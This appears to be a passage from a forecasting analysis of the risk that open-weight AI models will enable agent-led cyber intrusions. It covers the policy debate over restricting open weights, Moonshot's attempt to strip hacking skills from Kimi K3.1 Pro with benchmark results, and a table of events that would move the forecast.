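Saxe thinks such restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers, and wants security teams and their suppliers to get the best models quickly, even if some attackers get them too. The letter from Microsoft similarly argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagrees that open weights necessarily favour defenders, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). But he opposes a ban, partly because criminals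 would ignore it, and acknowledges that one would protect Anthropic from competition. Anthropic calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

Uren considers the debate over restricting the best models largely pointless, because open-weight models are already good enough for ordinary hacking and a model can't tell authorised security work from crime without knowing who is asking and why. Uren concludes that governments should concentrate on securing networks. When Uren wrote this in June 2026, open-weight models could not yet run a whole attack unaided. Kimi K3 did so on a simulated network a month later, which strengthens Uren's argument. But the argument applies only to abilities that open-weight models already have. No open-weight model is known to have solved Zero Energy, so restricting the models that can may still delay the spread of that ability by some months.

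As a rough calculation, if open weights arrive after five months and then lead to an average of 0.20 intrusions a month, there will be 3.8 intrusions over two years. Delaying the weights by another five months would prevent one of them. If defenders instead used the first five months well enough to halve the rate, they would prevent 1.9. Restriction therefore helps most when defenders use the time to prepare, and Uren is right that it otherwise only postpones the problem.

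Lambert welcomes a delay of 6 to 18 months between closed and open models, but objects to treating each new model as a reason to stop open releases. People raised similar alarms about GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, and both subsided. Similarly, *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) cited DeepSeek R1's score of over 90% on a test of hacking knowledge as evidence of significant offensive ability. In CAISI's practical tests, however, the model solved 17% of the capture-the-flag challenges in Cybench and 27% of the tasks in CVE-Bench.

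The absence of known open-weight attacks since then is weaker support for Lambert than it looks. GLM-5.2 had been available for about five and a half months by early December 2026. If attackers had used it an average of 0.20 times a month, there would be a one-in-three chance of no attacks in that period. At that rate, if investigators could identify the model in only a quarter of attacks, there would be a 75% chance that they had not identified it in any.

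Lambert also says that if open-weight models really keep up in hacking, and Mythos turns out to be of little help to defenders, governments should look at monitoring and perhaps regulating hacking ability specifically. Open-weight models now seem to be keeping up, at least on simulated networks. How much Mythos helps defenders remains uncertain, because Mosk's data rule out a doubling of attacks on Glasswing products but can't show whether the project reduced them.

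### Moonshot's attempt to remove hacking skills

Developers might be able to avoid the choice between openness and restriction by releasing models that are bad at hacking. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro after noticing that the model got better at exploiting flaws as training progressed (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. It removed both for the open release and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

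Moonshot then tested versions with and without the removal on its own unpublished benchmark. The model gets a program's source code, a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and up to three attempts to take control of the program. The results, including the comparisons that Constantin reports, were:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
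| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But it reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3, which Moonshot had released 100 days earlier. At that pace of improvement, it set the model back two and a half weeks, or about four weeks if progress is measured by the odds of success.

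Even this small effect is uncertain. All four scores are consistent with a test of 21 tasks, with 7, 17, 18 and 19 solved. If the test was that small, the model solved only two fewer tasks after the removal, which could easily be chance.

AISI's later tests don't settle the matter because they did not cover exploit writing or the model before the removal. But even after the removal, the model matched Mythos 5 at attacking simulated networks.

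The result is compatible with Moonshot's stated aim, quoted by AsiaOne, of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Maier adds that Moonshot considers the model weaker than closed models that have been public for at least three months. A developer that follows this principle can still release any ability a few months after a closed model has it. The principle therefore makes a lag of less than three months less likely but gives no reason to expect a long one.

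Thinking Machines applied a similar test to its Inkling models and released them after concluding that they added little risk beyond existing open-weight models. This test is reasonable for a single release. But each release raises the baseline that the next model is compared against, so the total risk can grow a good deal over many releases even if no single model adds much.

Thinking Machines expects removing data to be most promising in biology, where dangerous knowledge often depends on specific experimental results that a model can't infer. Exploiting software draws heavily on general programming skill, which developers want to keep in their models. Attackers with the weights could also try to train the missing skills back in.

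### What should move the forecast up or down

The table starts from the 75% forecast, which gives equal weight to open weights arriving after five months and after ten. Each row changes one assumption and recalculates the chance of an attack over a new 12-month period. The changes in the rates are judgements, so the results are a better guide to which news matters most than to the exact probabilities.

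| What happens | Change in the calculation | New forecast |
|---|---|---|
| An open-weight model solves Zero Energy | Open weights available from the first day | 95% |
| Somebody steals and publishes the weights of a closed model that can solve it | Open weights available from the first day | 95% |
| Developers report several break-ins using their best closed models, though none yet at a well-secured organisation | Closed-model rate doubles to 0.10 | 86% |
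| Investigators confirm an agent-led intrusion with Kimi K3.1 Pro within three months of the release of its weights | Open-weight rate rises to 0.35 | 84% |
| Criminals start selling access to a privately hosted open-weight hacking agent | Open-weight rate rises to 0.30 | 82% |
| Investigators find no agent-led intrusion with Kimi K3.1 Pro in 12 months | Open-weight rate falls to 0.125 | 67% |
| Independent tests show that removing data makes open-weight models much worse at hacking, and the main developers adopt it | Open-weight rate halves to 0.10 | 64% |
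| The measured lag grows to almost a year | Open weights arrive after ten months | 63% |
| China adopts export controls with an even chance of keeping such weights back all year | Half the weight goes to the original 45% | 60% |

The rates of 0.35 and 0.125 come from treating the original 0.20 as if it were based on one attack in five months. If investigators identify a quarter of attacks, 12 months of searching count as three. Finding no attacks in those 12 months gives 1 ÷ (5 + 3), or 0.125 a month. One confirmed attack in the first three months gives 2 ÷ (5 + 0.75), or about 0.35 a month. Both updates assume that attackers would adopt a stronger open-weight model about as readily as they adopted Kimi K3.1 Pro.

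The Chinese export controls are a real possibility. AsiaOne reports that draft rules from October 2026 would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that use AI to find flaws. It is unclear whether the rules would cover a general model that is good at hacking, and developers outside China could also release one, so the table gives the rules only an even chance of working.

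When two of these events happen together, the forecaster should change both rates and recalculate instead of adding the percentage points. Reports of closed-model break-ins alone add 11 points to the 75%, and a criminal hosting service alone adds seven, but the two together give 90% rather than the 93% that addition would give.

Some news should barely change the forecast. A high score on a test of hacking knowledge is weak evidence of practical ability, as DeepSeek R1 showed, and a few determined attackers may still use a model with few downloads. Even the strongest indicator in the table should change the forecast less when the question requires a published report. If an open-weight model solved Zero Energy tomorrow, the chance of an attack within a year would be 95%, but the chance that anyone would report one by then would be only 53%, under the same assumptions about delays and missed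 cases.
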